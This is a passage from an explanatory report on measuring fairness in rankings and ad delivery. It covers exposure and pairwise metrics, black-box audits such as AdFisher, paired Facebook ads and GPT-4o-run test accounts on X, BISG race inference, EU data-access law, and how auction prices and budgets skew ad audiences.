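Shares treat a group's members as interchangeable within each cutoff. Exposure instead gives every position a weight for the attention it can expect. Singh and Joachims use a standard curve from search engineering, 1 / log₂(1 + rank), which produced the weights in the table. A group's total exposure is the sum of the weights at its members' positions, and dividing by the size of the group gives an average:

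**Exposure(G) = sum of the weights at G's positions / number of people in G**

The men's average is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.71, and the women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.39. The women are on average 0.03 less relevant, a difference of under 4%, but they get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims write "30% less", which does not match their own weights.)

The simplest standard is that both groups should have equal average exposure. This standard ignores relevance, so it would demand the same result if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Singh and Joachims therefore also propose exposure in proportion to relevance:

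**Exposure(men) / average relevance(men) = Exposure(women) / average relevance(women)**

In the example, exposure divided by relevance is 0.71 / 0.81 = 0.88 for the men and 0.39 / 0.78 = 0.50 for the women. The men therefore get 1.75 times as much exposure relative to their relevance as the women do. A fair list would have a ratio of 1, which would require an average exposure of about 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women.

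It can be impossible to give groups exposure in proportion to their relevance. With three people in each group, these weights never give one group more than 1.82 times the other's exposure. If the women's average relevance were 0.02, proportionality would require the men to get about 40 times the women's exposure. Even if every woman were ranked below every man, the women would count as over-exposed.

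Singh and Joachims call this proportional rule a "disparate treatment constraint". Their similar "disparate impact constraint" applies to expected clicks, which they estimate by multiplying exposure by relevance. Neither is the legal test of the same name, because both compare only the results, not the reasons for them.

Exposure may also be the wrong thing to measure. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity vs. Equality* that the same exposure benefits sellers differently, since an established brand may care mostly about sales while a new one needs to be seen. They give each seller its own values for a view and for a sale, then compare the seller's total gain with the gain it expects. Proportional exposure is the special case in which only views have value.

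### Evening out attention over time

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to individuals. They observe that a single list will almost never achieve it, because attention falls steeply from one position to the next even when relevance hardly changes. They therefore add up each person's attention and relevance over a series of rankings, and require the same ratio for everyone:

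**total attention(A) / total relevance(A) = total attention(B) / total relevance(B)**

In the example, the man in first place has 17% of the list's total relevance but gets 30% of the attention. The woman in last place has 16% of the relevance and gets 11% of the attention. The third man also gets slightly too little attention, 15.1% for 16.8% of the relevance, although the men as a group get far too much. If the site moved everyone up one position at each new search and sent the person in first place to the bottom, each applicant would have a sixth of the attention after six searches, within about half a percentage point of their share of the relevance.

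This suits drivers or holiday hosts, who appear in thousands of rankings, but it does less for someone who applies for one job and appears at the bottom of the only list the employer reads.

### Comparing pairs

Beutel and colleagues ask how often a system gets a comparison right. They take two items shown to the same user, of which the user clicked only one, and check whether the system had ranked that one higher. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, write the accuracy for groups G and H as:

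**A(G > H) = P(system ranks x above y, given that x is better than y, x is in G and y is in H)**

A fair system would rank a better female candidate above a male one as often as it ranks a better male candidate above a female one. Another six-item example from Beutel and colleagues shows why the items compared have to come from different groups. In one list, the user clicks an item from group A in fourth place, behind two A items and one B item. In another, the user clicks a B item in fourth place, behind all three A items. Each clicked item is above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is 40% in both lists, even though the clicked B item is below every A item.

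For the six applicants, the result depends on what "better" means. If it means a higher relevance score, no woman is better than any man, and the site has made no mistakes. But a woman's relevance of 0.78 means that 78% of employers would find her suitable, and they may not be the same employers who would find a given man suitable. If employers judge each applicant independently, an employer would want only the woman in about 15% of man-woman comparisons and only the man in about 18%. Because the site ranks every man above every woman, it is right whenever the employer wants only the man and wrong whenever the employer wants only the woman.

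Beutel and colleagues found a milder version of this in a large recommender system at Google. For a small share of requests, they put two randomly chosen items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. They compared a sensitive group of items, about 0.2% of the total, with all other items. The system's overall accuracy was 8.3% higher for the other items, and the advantage rose to 35.6% in pairs with one item from each group. The system ranked the group's items above others about as often as users preferred them, but it was much less accurate when a user wanted an item from the group.

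A model can predict click rates correctly on average for two groups and still rank every item from the more popular group above every item from the other. This happens if it gives each item the average click rate of its group.

Pairwise measures need reliable judgments of who is better. Narasimhan and colleagues note that raters often know one group best, so their comparisons across groups can be less consistent. In that case, the researchers suggest checking accuracy only within groups, or ignoring the ratings and requiring each group to come out on top in half of the cross-group pairs. Their method also works for age without dividing people into old and young. It can compare accuracy on pairs where the older candidate is better with accuracy on pairs where the younger one is better.

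### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals instead of groups. Their rule is that people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances:

**D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)**

Here d(x, y) is how different two people, x and y, are for the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to x's possible outcomes, and D is the difference between two such sets. If two applicants differ by 0.01, their chances of any outcome may differ by at most 0.01.

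The rule was meant for classifying people, but it can be applied to positions in a list. Every fixed order of the six applicants then breaks it. For example, if the third man is certain to be third and the first woman fourth, D is 1, although their relevance differs by only 0.01. A lottery that gave everyone the same chance of each position would satisfy the rule but ignore the relevance scores. One that slightly favoured the more relevant applicants could also satisfy it.

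Dwork and colleagues, writing with advertising in mind, describe a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. They argue that equal shares between demographic groups would not ensure fairness, because a company could do business with the "wrong" members of a minority. For example, it could show a good card to the right number of minority visitors but choose those least likely to qualify.

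Dwork and colleagues say that deciding how similar two people are is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could set the distances between people in public. The choice of distances largely determines what the rule counts as fair. If distance had depended on schooling, for example, Duke Power's diploma requirement could have satisfied the rule.

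### One list, several verdicts

The same six-person list passes some of these tests and fails others.

| Measure | Result | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share at every cutoff | Worst possible score | No |
| Significance test at every cutoff | Could be chance | Yes |
| Equal group exposure | 0.71 against 0.39 | No |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | Ratio of 1.75 instead of 1 | No |
| Attention over many searches | First man gets 30%, relevance share 17% | No, if the order never changes |
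| Pairwise accuracy, by relevance score | No mistakes | Yes |
| Pairwise accuracy, by each employer's wishes | 100% when the man is wanted, 0% when the woman is | No |
| Similar chances for similar people | Fixed and different positions | No |

No other order would pass them all. Only sorting by relevance avoids every mistake, as judged by the scores, but it produces the worst shares. If men and women alternate, starting with a man, the shares are as close to equal as they can be at every cutoff, but the men still get a third more exposure than the women. The exposure gap is smallest when one group has first, fifth and sixth place. That group's average exposure is then 0.58 and the other's is 0.52, so one fixed list can't give equal or proportional exposure. A site can equalise exposure only by showing different orders to different employers. For example, half the employers could see a man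 first, then three women, then two men, and the other half could see the same order with men and women swapped.

Tests on larger systems also produce conflicting results. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared measures of how evenly recommenders serve individual users with measures of how evenly they serve groups. No individual measure consistently ranked the systems in the same order as any group measure, so neither kind can replace the other. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine measures to a résumé ranker, using artificial résumés that differed only in signs of traits such as sex or age. Changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance for every trait. Measures of how far candidates moved and how good the ranking was gave borderline results,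 but one of these was for the neutral résumés, so a borderline result isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

### What the measures take for granted

Several of the measures treat relevance as a fact. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's advantage of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased. If so, the women are just as good, but proportional exposure would still give them slightly less exposure. This would stop the ranking from magnifying the prejudice but would not remove it. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when a ranking is probably biased and nobody can confidently correct the bias.

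The attention weights are usually an assumption too. If attention halved with each position, the men in the example would get eight times the women's exposure instead of 1.8 times. If employers read all six profiles with equal care, men and women would get equal exposure. A site can estimate its own weights by experiment, but outsiders often have to use weights from elsewhere.

Groups also overlap. Suppose a ranking contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Average exposure is 0.71 for Black men and white women, and 0.39 for Black women and white men. Men and women then both average 0.55, as do Black and white people, so checking sex and race separately would show no disparity, even though Black women get little more than half the exposure of Black men. Checking each combination would reveal this gap, but it requires knowing everyone's traits and leaves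 fewer people in each group. Beutel and colleagues knew the group of only a small percentage of their items.

Finally, equal averages can hide a concentration of exposure on a few members of each group. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, address this with the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For M people:

**GEI(α) = 1 / (M × α × (α − 1)) × Σ [(person's exposure / average exposure)^α − 1]**

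The index is 0 when everyone has the same exposure. Whoever uses it chooses α. Lower values make the index more sensitive to people who get very little exposure, and higher values make it more sensitive to those who get a great deal. The formula is slightly different when α is 0 or 1. The index is exactly the sum of a between-group part, which is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average exposure, and a within-group part, which is the rest.

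For the six applicants, with α = 2, the total is 0.080 in any order, because every order hands out the same six weights. Only the split changes:

| Order | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Three men, three women | 53% | 47% |
| Alternating, starting with a man | 13% | 87% |
| One man, three women, two men | 2% | 98% |

Rearranging a single list can therefore move this inequality from between the groups to within them, but it can't reduce it. In the last order, men and women have nearly equal average weights, but one man has a weight of 1.00 while the other two have 0.39 and 0.36, less than any of the women.

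Li and colleagues used the index to compare eight methods of spreading exposure among video game brands, game publishers and breweries. They grouped these businesses by catalogue size or popularity, so the results are about the measure, not discrimination against protected groups. In one beer recommender, FairRec was the fairest method at α = 0 and 0.5, but ElasticRank was the fairest at 1 and 2. On data from the games store Steam, most of the inequality was within groups when the researchers grouped publishers by catalogue size, but much more of it was between groups when they used popularity.

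At α = 0, the formula cannot be computed if any provider has no exposure, so Li and colleagues add a tiny amount to every provider's exposure. Raising that amount from a trillionth to a billionth of the average reversed the order of two methods on the Steam data. They advise evaluators to report the amount added and how many providers had no exposure.

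## How can outsiders test a system they cannot see inside?

To measure fairness, an auditor needs to know who appeared where, who saw them, and which group each person belongs to. Platforms hold most of that data, and outsiders start with almost none of it. Outsiders can still run a black-box audit, in which they vary a system's inputs and record its outputs.

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an internet platform for discrimination. The most direct is to read the code. This can expose a rule that openly uses a protected trait, but ranking systems now learn much of their behaviour from data. X, formerly Twitter, has published the source code of its recommendation system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't verify that code without the trained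 model and the data it runs on. It adds that the patterns auditors look for often result from what a system optimises, and are hard to find by reading code.

A survey can show how people experience a system, but people misremember what they saw, and a woman can't report a job ad she was never shown. Scraping uses a program to send many queries and save the results. It suits questions about what everyone sees, such as the share of women in image results for "CEO", but it reveals little about personalised results.

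Researchers can create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and control how they differ. But scripted accounts may not behave enough like people to trigger the personalisation researchers want to study. In a crowdsourced audit, real people run the tests or share what they see, for example through a browser extension. Their behaviour is genuine, but researchers have little control over who volunteers and can't change just one trait of a volunteer.

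### Why auditors assign traits at random

Suppose 500 men and 500 women share the ads they see with researchers, and the men see more ads for executive jobs. Their sex may be the reason, but the men may also read more business news, go online at different times or live in richer cities, and any of these could affect the ads. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have recorded, but there may be others they don't know about.

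A researcher can randomly assign a sex to fake accounts, which is impossible with real people. If a coin toss decides which accounts are declared male and which female, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and statistics can show how large a gap in results chance alone would produce.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a tool called AdFisher to run experiments of this kind on Google's ads. Google had a page called Ad Settings, where users could see and change the sex, age and interests on their advertising profile. The main experiment on sex had five steps:

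1. AdFisher started ten fresh browsers on one computer, with no history or cookies, so that they looked almost identical to Google.
2. It chose five of the ten at random and set their sex to female on the Ad Settings page. It set the other five to male.
3. All ten visited the same 100 popular employment websites.
4. Each browser then loaded the Times of India website several times, and AdFisher saved the text ads that Google placed there.
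5. AdFisher repeated this with new browsers until it had 100 batches of ten. Because ads change over time, it compared browsers only with others in the same batch.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to tell from the ads alone whether a browser's gender was set to male or female, so they didn't have to guess which ads would differ. After training on 900 browsers, it correctly classified about 93% of the other 100, compared with about half expected from guessing.

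AdFisher used a permutation test to check that this result was not due to chance. If the setting had no effect on the ads, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and the classifier should do about as well with the labels shuffled. The test data had ten batches of ten browsers, and each batch can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. That allows an enormous number of shuffles, of which AdFisher tried a million. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier scores at least as well as it did with the real labels. Even after a correction for running several experiments, it was below 0.00005. The test does not assume that the browsers are independent, which matters because they all draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

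The two ads that best predicted that a browser was "male" came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

The finding depended heavily on that one advertiser. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, in July, the ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 were in male browsers, but that was too few to establish a difference, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 55%. Two variations that month, one of them using the Guardian's website, were also inconclusive. These results don't show that Google treated the sexes alike in July, because this kind of experiment can't prove that there is no effect.

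The researchers also could not establish who caused the difference in May. The coaching service might have asked Google to aim its ads at men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click. Other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Any of these could have produced the same results, and the researchers could not see the bids and targeting choices they needed to tell them apart.

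The browsers in AdFisher's experiment differed only in their gender setting, which limits what we can learn from it about real men and women. The experiment makes the first of the two comparisons Lily Hu distinguished, in which the imaginary man has exactly the woman's browsing history. A system could ignore the setting and still separate men from women by the websites they visit, and the experiment would not detect it.

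### Paired ads

An auditor can buy ads to find out how a platform treats real men and women. One ad is not enough. If a job ad reaches more men, that may be because more men were online that day or because rival advertisers were paying more to reach women.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, dealt with this on Facebook by running ads side by side that differed only in the feature they wanted to test, such as the picture or the job. In the simplest version, the auditor runs two ads and compares women's shares of the two audiences, s₁ and s₂:

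**Skew = s₂ − s₁**

Suppose women are 30% of the people who see an ad for lumber workers and 70% of those who see an ad for cashiers, a skew of 40 percentage points. If fewer women than usual were online, that would have affected both ads, so it can't explain the gap.

The comparison works only if the ads are alike in every other respect. Ali and colleagues ran them at the same time because different people use Facebook at different hours. Within each experiment, they kept the audience, budget and goal the same, except when testing one of these. Most ads ran for about six hours with a budget of $20 a day and the goal of getting clicks on a link. The researchers compared the ads' reach, not their impressions.

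An auditor's own ads can also compete with each other for the same viewer. To prevent this, the researchers generated 20 lists, each of a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list, which gave the researchers separate audiences that were alike on average. They ran copies of the same ad on different lists to see whether the results repeated. When they ran some of the experiments on all US users instead, they found equivalent skews, so competition between their own ads probably mattered little.

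With this design, they showed that Facebook's delivery could skew job and housing ads by sex and race even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. A platform could reply that one group was better qualified for the jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controls for this by pairing two jobs that need similar qualifications but employ men and women in different proportions. The researchers still found skew on Facebook but none on LinkedIn. Auditors can also run two copies of one ad and vary how the platform treats them. Imana and colleagues did this to test a system that Meta introduced to even out the audiences of some ads.

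Because the method measures the difference between two ads, it misses anything that affects both equally. If rivals outbid an employer for women's attention, both of its ads may reach too few women even though the measured skew is zero. A large skew does show that the platform treated the ads differently, but one pair can't show whether the picture, the text or the link caused this. Auditors have to run more ads, changing one part at a time, to find out.

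### AI agents as test users

Researchers can now use language models to run fake accounts that react to what they read. Morosini and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on US election day in November 2024.

They wrote 14 personas, each describing an invented person's age, sex, location, race, education and political outlook. They based these on US census data and a Pew Research Center classification of voters. They assigned each persona to 80 accounts. Whenever X showed an account a post, the model decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted anything.

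The 80 accounts for each persona had the same instructions, and the researchers randomly divided the accounts into four groups of 20. One group gave X the persona's own details, and each of the others changed one signal: the date of birth, the sex suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. A persona written as a young woman could therefore appear to X as a much older woman while still choosing posts as the young woman would.

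Each account divided its time between two feeds. X's algorithm chooses the posts in "For You", while "Following" lists posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The researchers measured how much more often six kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts, appeared in For You than in Following, then tested whether changing a signal altered that gap. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

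Averaged over all personas, the signals had little effect. Only two of the 18 estimates, which covered three signals and six kinds of content, were significant at the 5% level. An older age widened the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location narrowed the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons. Changing the apparent sex had no significant effect on any kind of content.

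The results for individual personas varied more. Of 252 estimates, 26 passed the 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about 13. For every kind of content, the researchers could also reject the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. Some effects went in opposite directions, so the same change of signal could bring one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer, and an average would hide both effects. This gives auditors a good reason to look at subgroups, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular subgroup, because perhaps half of the 26 results are flukes and there is no way to tell which. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

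They found larger differences by political outlook, which US discrimination law usually doesn't cover. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in For You than in Following, while right-leaning personas saw no significant difference. Right-leaning posts were 22% more common in For You for left-leaning personas and 25% more common for right-leaning ones. For right-leaning personas, left-leaning posts were also 17% less common in For You. These figures don't isolate the effect of X's ranking, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

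GPT-4o may like posts that a real person with the same profile would ignore. This matters less for comparisons within a persona, since all 80 accounts share the same habits. But the accounts were new and the period was unusually political. The lack of an average effect could mean that X doesn't use sex, or that it never inferred a sex from the display names. The design also keeps behaviour fixed, as AdFisher did, so it can't detect unequal treatment that arises because men and women behave differently online.

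### How auditors learn who belongs to which group

Researchers who use fake accounts choose each account's traits. Paired ads reach real people, so the auditor has to find out the traits of those who saw them. This is fairly simple for sex, which users declare to Facebook, but harder for race, which Facebook's reports omit.

Ali and colleagues inferred the race of people who saw their Facebook ads by using North Carolina's public voter records, which list names, addresses and race. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. Facebook reports where people see an ad, so a viewer in Raleigh was probably one of the white voters and a viewer in Charlotte one of the Black voters. The researchers also built a second list with the areas reversed, to distinguish the effect of race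 from that of location. About 10% of viewers were outside all of these areas, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, so the researchers could not infer their race.

Only a few US states publish voters' race, and the records omit people who haven't registered. Some auditors therefore use labels that the platforms infer. LinkedIn, for example, infers age from graduation dates and sex from first names, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). Google classifies users as male, female or unknown, based on their settings or browsing.

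Corpus and Koenecke note that outside checks disagree about how accurate such labels are, and that labels from data brokers have been less accurate than a coin toss. The "unknown" users are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with lower income and social status. An audit that leaves them out may miss some of the people it most needs to include.

The most common way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Researchers have used it to study lending, healthcare and tax audits, and Meta uses it to estimate the racial make-up of ad audiences. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

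**P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, one scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain neighbourhood. For a person with that surname who lives there, the weight for Black is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the weight for white is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The estimated probability that this person is Black is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or two thirds.

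The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. The assumption fails if, for example, most Black families with a certain surname live in one city.

An auditor building an audience needs a definite label for each person, and usually gets it by applying a threshold to the estimated probability. With a threshold of 50%, the person in the example is labelled Black, despite an estimated one-in-three chance that they are white. Imana and colleagues tested BISG with this threshold on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose race they could check in the records. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. If the probabilities had been accurate, most of the people labelled Black would have been Black, so BISG was overconfident about these voters.

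### How wrong labels distort measured skew

Errors like these can hide real skew. Suppose an auditor runs two ads for an audience of 10,000, half labelled Black and half labelled white. The neutral ad reaches 6.5% of everyone. The job ad reaches 5.2% of Black people and 7.8% of everyone else. The table compares the results under correct labels and under labels as unreliable as BISG's were in North Carolina. With the unreliable labels, about half of the people labelled Black are Black, and so are about 14% of those labelled white.

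| | Correct labels | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad: viewers labelled Black | 260 | 325 |
| Job ad: viewers labelled white | 390 | 372 |
| Share labelled Black, job ad | 40% | 47% |
| Share labelled Black, neutral ad | 50% | 50% |
| Measured skew | 10 points | 3 points |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Of the 325 viewers, 130 are Black and 195 are not. Because the job ad reaches the mislabelled people at the higher rate, it appears to treat the two groups more equally than it does. The test statistic is the measured skew divided by the typical size of a chance difference. The auditor easily finds the skew with correct labels, but with BISG labels the measured skew could be due to chance.

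Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, wrong labels always shrink a real skew and never create one where there is none. The most important assumption is that delivery depends on people's true race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. This may not hold if, for example, a platform shows fewer job ads in mostly Black neighbourhoods. It would then also disadvantage white residents whom BISG had mislabelled as Black because of their address, and the labels could exaggerate the gap between Black and white people. The researchers cite an earlier study of Uber users in which inferring race led to errors in both directions.

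An auditor can reduce the problem by using a larger audience or a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But a stricter threshold also excludes people whose names and addresses give a less certain estimate of their race, which makes it harder to assemble a large enough audience.

The researchers also propose a correction that uses the known error rates. In the example, the auditor doesn't know the job ad's delivery rate for Black people, b, or for everyone else, w. The two counts are enough to work them out:

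**2,500b + 2,500w = 325**

**700b + 4,300w = 372**

The solution is about 5.2% for Black people and 7.8% for everyone else, which are the true rates. In simulations, the corrected audit detected skews that an uncorrected one missed. But the simulations used only the average error. In a real campaign the counts also vary by chance, and the correction magnifies that variation along with any real skew. The researchers left this for future work, so it is unclear how often the correction would raise a false alarm.

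### Cost, permission and access to data

Experiments with simulated users are cheap. Datta and colleagues ran 21 with more than 17,000 simulated users, and estimated that these cost advertisers about $400 in total. Buying ads costs more, and Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their study. Corpus and Koenecke argue that the expense and effort of rigorous audits discourage people from using them on real campaigns.

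Fake accounts also tend to break a platform's terms of service. In the United States, Sandvig and other researchers sued because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal judge held that merely breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under that law. The ruling concerned criminal liability, although Morosini and colleagues describe the case as allowing researchers to violate terms of service. Platforms can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected ads through a browser extension that volunteers installed.

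An official role doesn't guarantee much more access. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, Meta must report its results to an outside reviewer, currently the consultancy Guidehouse. Meta proposed the reviewer, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Imana and colleagues explain in their evaluation of the settlement that Guidehouse recalculates Meta's results from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse has no access to internal data and doesn't run test ads, so it can do little to check those totals.

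Imana, Korolova and Heidemann have proposed platform-supported auditing. An auditor would submit an ad and an audience, and the platform would return statistics on the relevance scores its model gave the ad for each group, with random noise added to protect individual users. The auditor could test the model's predictions directly without seeing its code, but the platform would have to cooperate, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

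In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, researchers at a research organisation can ask a national regulator for access to data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data, though it can request changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

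Article 40 also covers access to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Researchers with access to a platform's data may still be unable to compare ethnic groups, because the platform may never have recorded users' ethnicity. Collecting that information is also difficult in the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent and some scientific research. Inferring a trait doesn't necessarily avoid the prohibition, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The prohibition doesn't cover data on sex or age, so an audit by either faces fewer legal obstacles.

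The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds an exception that lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in the high-risk AI systems they develop. These include systems for targeting job ads and filtering job applications. The exception applies only if using sensitive data is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems without developing them. The exception allows companies to test their own systems, but it doesn't entitle outside researchers to the data.

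## Why does an ad meant for everyone reach mostly one group?

An audit can show that a platform delivered an ad unevenly without showing why. The platform may predict that one group is less likely to click, or other advertisers may be paying more to reach that group. The ad's budget, its picture and the clicks it has already received can also affect who sees it. To tell these causes apart, researchers have run experiments, mostly on Facebook, that change one cause at a time.

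### Two ways to lose an auction

Suppose an employer advertises a job to both sexes. It bids 10 for a click, and the ad has a quality score of 0.05. The platform's model predicts that 2% of women and 3% of men will click. Under Meta's total-value formula, the ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a woman and 10 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35 for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.30 in every auction, the platform shows the job ad to all of the men and none of the women.

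Now suppose the model predicts a 2.5% chance of a click for everyone, so the job ad is worth 0.30 for both sexes. Other companies bid more for women, so the best rival ad is worth 0.35 when the viewer is a woman and 0.25 when the viewer is a man. The job ad again reaches only men, although the model's predictions are the same for both sexes.

| Cause | Job ad, female viewer | Best rival, female viewer | Job ad, male viewer | Best rival, male viewer |
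|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Prices differ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Real audiences are less extreme because rivals vary from one auction to the next. If the best rival in the first case could be worth anything from 0.20 to 0.40, with every value equally likely, the job ad would win a quarter of the auctions for women and three quarters of those for men. With equal numbers of men and women online, a difference of one percentage point in the predictions would then produce an audience that is 75% male.

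In both rows of the table, the employer could reach everyone by bidding 13 instead of 10. An advertiser with more money can therefore avoid some skew by bidding higher, whatever the skew's cause.

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that ran on Facebook in 191 countries and was set to be shown to both men and women. Men still saw it 20% more often, according to a magazine report quoted in *They modeled this* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to advertisers paying more to reach young women. A system that looks for the cheapest results will then spend a job advertiser's money on men, even if it doesn't predict who wants the job.

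Ali and colleagues point out that the women who saw the ad clicked on it at a higher rate than the men. This makes lack of interest among women seem an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the women who saw the ad may have been more likely to click than women in general. If showing ads to women costs more, the platform may pay to show this one to a woman only when it expects her to be especially likely to click.

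The measured price difference on Facebook was also very small. A click cost about 12 cents for either sex, and a tiny fraction of a cent more for women, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. Tucker told the magazine that such differences can add up. The figure also covers only clicks that the ad received and leaves out auctions it lost because the price was too high, so it may understate how much harder women were to reach.

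Tests on other platforms gave mixed results. On Google, $181 bought about 38,000 impressions among men and 29,000 among women, at 19 cents for a man and 20 cents for a woman. (The report describes these prices as the cost of showing the ad, but they match the total only if they are prices per click.) The gap was much wider on Instagram, at 95 cents for a man and $1.74 for a woman. On Twitter, reaching women also cost more, at about 70 cents per thousand impressions compared with 60 cents for men. But women still saw the ad more often there, with 66,000 impressions to men's 52,000, so a higher price doesn't always keep an ad from women. Marginal Revolution adds that these price gaps may vary considerably over time.

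Newer campaigns on Google show the effect of price more directly. The state agency that advertised help for small businesses ran some campaigns aimed only at men and others aimed only at women, alternating between them for six weeks in early 2025. Each campaign had its own budget, so Google couldn't shift money from one sex to the other. In the campaigns that maximised clicks, Corpus and Koenecke found that men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which means that showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. The gap was much smaller in campaigns that also included people whose sex Google had not inferred, so the price of reaching women seems to depend partly on how narrowly an advertiser targets them.

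### Small budgets reach more men

Lambrecht and Tucker observed prices but did not change them. Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation in 2019 by running Facebook ads with the same picture, text and audience but different daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. They ran several copies at each budget.

The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the researchers targeted all US adults on Facebook and −0.73 when they used audiences built from random phone numbers. A correlation of −1 would mean that the share of men fell in a straight line as the budget rose.

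Every copy of the ad was identical, so its content can't explain this result. The pattern is consistent with advertisers competing more to reach women, and with Facebook losing most of the contested auctions when it bids for an advertiser with a small budget. The researchers could not see the rival bids, so they could not confirm this explanation. Whatever the cause, a small employer's low-budget job ad may reach a smaller share of women than the same ad from a richer competitor.

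### What the picture does

To isolate the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. They started with almost empty ads, which had a blank picture and no text. The bodybuilding ad linked to a bodybuilding website, and the cosmetics ad linked to a women's magazine. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad, so the link alone made some difference.

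Adding text and a headline did little to change who saw each ad. When the researchers added pictures, more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. They then swapped the pictures. The ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women, which suggests that Facebook also used the text or the link.

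The researchers also swapped the pictures after the ads had been running for about six and a half hours. Within an hour, each ad was reaching almost the same audience the other had reached before the swap. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so a sudden change in viewers' behaviour probably didn't cause the shift.

### Predictions before anyone reacts

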